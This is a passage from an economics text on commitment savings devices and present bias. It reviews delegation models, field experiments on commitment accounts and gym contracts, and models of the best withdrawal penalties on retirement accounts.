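Assumption A does little to help someone who does not know the distribution. Two papers from 2026 study this problem in the delegation model with a fixed bias, so their results do not carry over directly to savings. Jia derives a random cap for a principal who knows only the average shock. A higher average raises the caps and makes them less variable, while a larger bias lowers them and makes them more variable.

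*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the principal knows only that the right action lies between 0 and 1. The agent wants an action higher by b, and the principal judges each rule by its largest expected squared error in any state. Among rules without randomness, it is optimal to allow every action if b is at most 1/2 and to fix the action at 1/2 if b is larger. Any rule that responds to the agent's information exposes the principal to his full bias in some state.

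She can do better by randomising. Suppose b = 1/2, so the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. If she sets the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1, the worst-case loss falls to 0.1875. The best rule lowers it to about 0.166. This rule always offers a default action of about 0.41 and always forbids the actions just above it, up to at least 0.59. Above that gap, it usually allows a range of actions with random lower and upper limits. The gap keeps the agent at the default when the right action is low, because the next available action is too high to tempt him.

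## When people differ in present bias or do not foresee it

So far, self-0 has known her β and chosen a restriction to suit it. Economists call such a person sophisticated. A naive person expects her β to be 1 and sees no reason to restrict herself. A partially naive person expects some temptation but underestimates it. Experiments provide some evidence that people want restrictions, and rather more evidence that they choose them badly.

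### How strict an account people choose

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, gave American adults money to divide between a liquid account and a commitment account. Their first experiment had 495 participants from an online survey panel run by the research organisation RAND. Each participant decided how to divide $50, $100 and $500, and a lottery then determined which amount she received. She also chose the commitment account's end date, up to a year ahead. Depending on her randomly assigned group, withdrawing from that account early carried a 10% penalty, carried a 20% penalty or was impossible.

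The liquid account paid 22% interest a year, so that few people would gain by withdrawing the money to pay off a credit card. The commitment account paid slightly less, the same or slightly more. The table shows the average share of the money that participants put into the commitment account.

| Early withdrawals from the commitment account | It pays 21% | It pays 22% | It pays 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
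| 10% penalty | 28% | 39% | 58% |
| 20% penalty | not tested | 45% | 61% |
| Not allowed | not tested | 56% | 60% |

When both accounts pay 22%, a person who is naive or has no present bias gains nothing from the commitment account. Some participants may have used it only because they thought the researchers wanted them to. But that would not explain why stricter versions attracted more money, since each participant saw only one version. A sophisticated saver does have a reason to prefer a stricter account, because she will not deposit money she expects to withdraw early, and a higher penalty lets her lock away more without paying it later. The difference between 39% and 56% is statistically significant, but the difference between 39% and 45% is not.

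When the commitment account paid 23%, strictness made no clear difference to deposits. The extra interest attracts people who do not want commitment, and they deposit less as the penalty rises. Beshears and colleagues infer that the sample contained both such people and sophisticated savers, and that the two groups' responses roughly cancelled out.

A second experiment, with 550 other panel members and equal interest on all accounts, gave similar results. Participants who could use only one of the two restricted accounts put 54% of their money into it if it banned early withdrawals and 46% if it charged a 10% penalty. Those who could use both put 34% into the stricter account and 16% into the other. Another version allowed early withdrawals only in a financial emergency, but participants just had to declare one. This resembles Halac and Yared's escape clause, but without the check. The account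 attracted only 45%, perhaps because participants could lie so easily that it offered little commitment.

In this experiment, the researchers ignored the choices of about half the participants and put all their money into the liquid account. After 60 days, people who had received the division they chose still held about 7 percentage points more of their money than those whose choices were ignored. They may have saved less elsewhere, but the researchers could not observe their other savings. The sums were also small windfalls that earned unusually high interest rates, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much people would lock away for retirement.

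### Penalties that are too low

A person who wants commitment can still choose a form that harms her. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied 913 people in low-income areas of the southern Philippines. Each made a savings plan for an upcoming expense, such as school fees, and received an ordinary bank account. Half of them could also open an account that committed them to regular instalments. Those who opened one set their own penalty for defaulting, which went to charity.

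Of the people offered the instalment account, 27% opened one. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about $10, compared with 148 pesos for another account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet 55% of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

More than half of the defaults came immediately after clients opened the account, and most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan. Defaults caused by unexpected needs would probably have been spread over the life of the plan. John therefore suggests that many clients had set their penalties too low.

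For example, suppose paying an instalment reduces a saver's enjoyment by 100 units now and increases it by 140 later, and her β is 0.5. When the payment is due, the later benefit counts for 70, so she will pay only if the penalty for defaulting is at least 30. If she expects her β to be 0.6, she thinks the benefit will count for 84 and a penalty of 16 will be enough. She signs a contract with that penalty, defaults and loses 16. A penalty of at least 30 would have kept her to the plan, but it would also have hurt her more if a real emergency had forced her to default.

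A fully naive person would not sign up, because she sees no need to. In John's model, the people most at risk are those who know they need help but underestimate how much. The data fit this explanation. Among people with similar present bias, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open the account. If they did open one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

This mistake does less harm with a savings floor because the floor makes lower savings impossible. In the earlier example with evenly spread shocks, a self-0 whose β is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.8 sets the floor at 44.4% of wealth instead of the best level, 48.3%. The error costs her about 0.17% of wealth, but she is still about 2% better off than with full flexibility. A fully naive self-0 sets no floor and misses the whole 2.2% gain.

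### Signing up by mistake

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who accept commitment contracts really want commitment. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits over the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so a member should choose it only if she wants a push to exercise. Depending on the target, 32% to 64% chose it.

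Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they made fewer visits than these targets. Few gym members need a contract to help them exercise less, but between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. The researchers conclude that many people misjudge what such offers are worth to them.

They also measured the wish for commitment by how much members would pay for an incentive to visit. A member who expects to make eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, the difference shows how much she values the incentive's effect on her behaviour. By this measure, members valued an additional visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average, so they were at least partly aware of their temptation. But members who valued this effect more were no more likely to accept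 the contracts. Telling members that people tend to overestimate their attendance made them less likely to accept a contract for more visits.

Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, while members on average believed theirs was 0.84. They also estimate that people who accepted the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average. Many missed the target, and others put off their visits and crowded too many into the last days. A payment for each visit would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

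These mistakes make take-up weaker evidence that people want commitment. They weaken the evidence from the savings experiments less, because random misjudgement could lead people to use a commitment account but would not make stricter accounts more attractive.

### When providers cannot observe present bias

Even if everyone is sophisticated, differences in present bias make it harder to supply the right restriction. *Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti, 2015) studies a firm or government that offers commitment devices to people with different degrees of bias. If the provider can observe each person's bias, it can give her a device that leads her to do what self-0 wants in every situation.

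If the provider cannot tell who has present bias, people without it may choose devices meant for others. The working-paper version, Galperti (2012), explains this with savings accounts. An account for a biased saver rewards deposits and charges for withdrawals to offset her temptation. A saver without that temptation expects to collect the rewards and avoid the charges more often, so the account is worth more to her than to the biased saver. To keep her from choosing it, the provider makes the account less flexible. The provider can then use smaller rewards and charges, and an account with only one permitted choice would need none.

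This makes the biased saver worse off. The account limits both deposits and withdrawals, so she deposits too little when her needs are small and withdraws too little when they are large. The provider cannot tell who most needs commitment, so those people get less flexibility than they should.

The provider may also have to stop biased savers from choosing the account meant for people without present bias. It can do this by adding to that account an option to withdraw a very large amount. An unbiased saver will never use the option, but a biased saver expects that she would use it herself, so she avoids the account. In some cases, the provider must also distort what the unbiased saver actually does.

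American retirement accounts limit contributions and penalise withdrawals, which is broadly consistent with Galperti's results. But sorting people by the account they choose requires them to know their own bias. A fully naive saver would choose the account meant for people without bias, wrongly expecting never to use its tempting option.

### Compulsory accounts for naive savers

In *Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears and colleagues assume that everyone is naive, so the government has to impose the accounts. The government divides each household's wealth among one or more accounts, each with its own penalty for withdrawals before retirement. The government knows how needs and present bias vary across the population, but not the θ or β of any particular household. Their model allows transfers, unlike the 2006 model, and the government returns the penalties to the population.

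If everyone has the same β, a single account with a penalty close to 1 − β is almost the best possible system. With a penalty π, a household that withdraws a dollar receives 1 − π. Self-1 therefore withdraws money until

(1 − π)θU′(c) = βW′(k).

If π = 1 − β, the two factors cancel and leave θU′(c) = W′(k), which is self-0's condition for the right split. The penalty offsets the temptation and leaves the household free to respond to its needs. This achieves the first best if each extra dollar in retirement is worth the same. If extra dollars are worth less to richer retirees, the best penalty is slightly lower, because households with large needs pay more of the penalties and the government wants to shift money towards them.

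In the main calibration, utility is logarithmic and the taste shocks follow a bell curve around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Beshears and colleagues measure each system's benefit as the percentage increase in wealth that would be equally beneficial if all accounts were fully liquid. With β = 0.6, the benefit is 2.79% for one account, 2.54% for a pair with one liquid and one fully illiquid account, and 2.88% for the best possible rule. With β = 0.8, the benefit is 0.45% for the single account and 0.26% for the pair, so the single account's relative advantage is larger. When β is 0.4 or lower, the pair does slightly better than the single account.

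### Why two accounts work better when people differ

The results change when β is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, although the average is still 0.6.

| System | Gain, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|
| One account with the best penalty | 3.569% |
| One liquid and one illiquid account | 6.105% |
| The same pair plus an account with a 13% penalty | 6.137% |
| Upper bound for any rule | 6.144% |

No single penalty suits everyone, because under the 1 − β rule a household with β = 0.2 needs a penalty of 80% and one with β = 1 needs none. The government cannot set separate penalties because a household's choices reveal only the ratio θ/β. A household with a need of θ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 behaves like one with θ = 1.2 and β = 0.8, since the ratio is 1.5 for both. The government would like the second household to spend more, but it cannot tell the two apart.

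Beshears and colleagues first solve this problem for the case in which an extra dollar in retirement is always worth the same. The best penalty on an extra dollar of spending is then the average of 1 − β among the households that would choose that level of spending. If β is evenly spread and varies widely compared with needs, the average need stays the same over a range of θ/β. Within that range, a stronger wish to spend is not evidence of greater need, so the government should give all these households the same bundle.

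Combining a liquid account with an illiquid one does roughly this, because many households empty the liquid account and so spend the same amount. The 2006 paper reached the same pair of accounts by ruling out transfers. Here the pair does well because households differ, so a penalty that is right for some is badly wrong for others.

### Who gains and who loses

Making the second account completely illiquid instead of fully liquid is worth about 30% of wealth to households with β = 0.2. Households with β = 1 lose the equivalent of 0.23%, because they cannot spend enough when their needs are large. Households break even at β = 0.82, so if β is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, a little over a fifth of them lose. The average gain is large because the most tempted households gain so much.

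A smaller penalty on the second account can benefit everyone, even households with no present bias. The more tempted households pay most of the penalties, and the government shares the money among all households. As the penalty approaches 100%, withdrawals stop and so does this transfer. The best penalty is 85%, but it improves on complete illiquidity by only 0.00002% of wealth.

If households already have a liquid and an illiquid account, adding a third account with a 13% penalty is worth only another 0.032% of wealth. The third account lets households with large needs spend more, but it also lets strongly tempted households overspend. The penalties move money from people who are tempted or in need to people who are neither.

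### Comparison with American retirement accounts

The third account resembles the American 401(k) and IRA, retirement accounts that usually carry a 10% penalty for early withdrawals. Americans under 55 withdraw about 40 cents for every dollar they pay into such accounts. Retirement-plan managers and much of the press regard this as a failure. In the three-account model, however, households withdraw 90% of the third account early even though the government has chosen the best balances and penalty. A high rate of early withdrawal therefore does not by itself show that the penalty is too low.

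This is because the best system puts 47.4% of wealth into the illiquid account, 36.4% into the liquid one and 16.2% into the partly illiquid one. The illiquid account alone pays for almost as much consumption in retirement as during working life, so households have little reason to preserve the partly illiquid account. The United States requires much less illiquid saving, and most contributions to its 401(k)s and IRAs are voluntary, so they come disproportionately from people who face less temptation or have smaller needs. When Beshears and colleagues set the balances closer to American ones, with 20% of wealth completely illiquid, households in the model withdraw 31% of the partly illiquid money early. The best system in their model still has more compulsory saving than the American one.

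### How far the calculations can be trusted

These figures come from the June 2023 manuscript by Beshears and colleagues. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in March 2025 states the same two main results, one account when β is the same for everyone and two when it varies.

The second result holds up when risk aversion, the spread of needs or the spread of β changes. As long as β varies, the best penalty on a third account stays between 11% and 14%, and adding accounts beyond the liquid and illiquid pair is never worth more than 0.081% of wealth. But the model has only two periods, working life and retirement. It assumes that all households start with the same wealth, that the accounts do not affect how much they earn, and that needs are unrelated to present bias. The authors consider their assumed size of taste shocks plausible but know of no formal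 estimates, and they note that research on how β varies across people has only begun.

Like self-0 in the 2006 model, the planner gives present bias no weight. The 30% gain for a household with β = 0.2 is therefore measured by a standard that the household would reject when deciding what to spend. Because these households are naive, they would not have asked for the restriction beforehand either.
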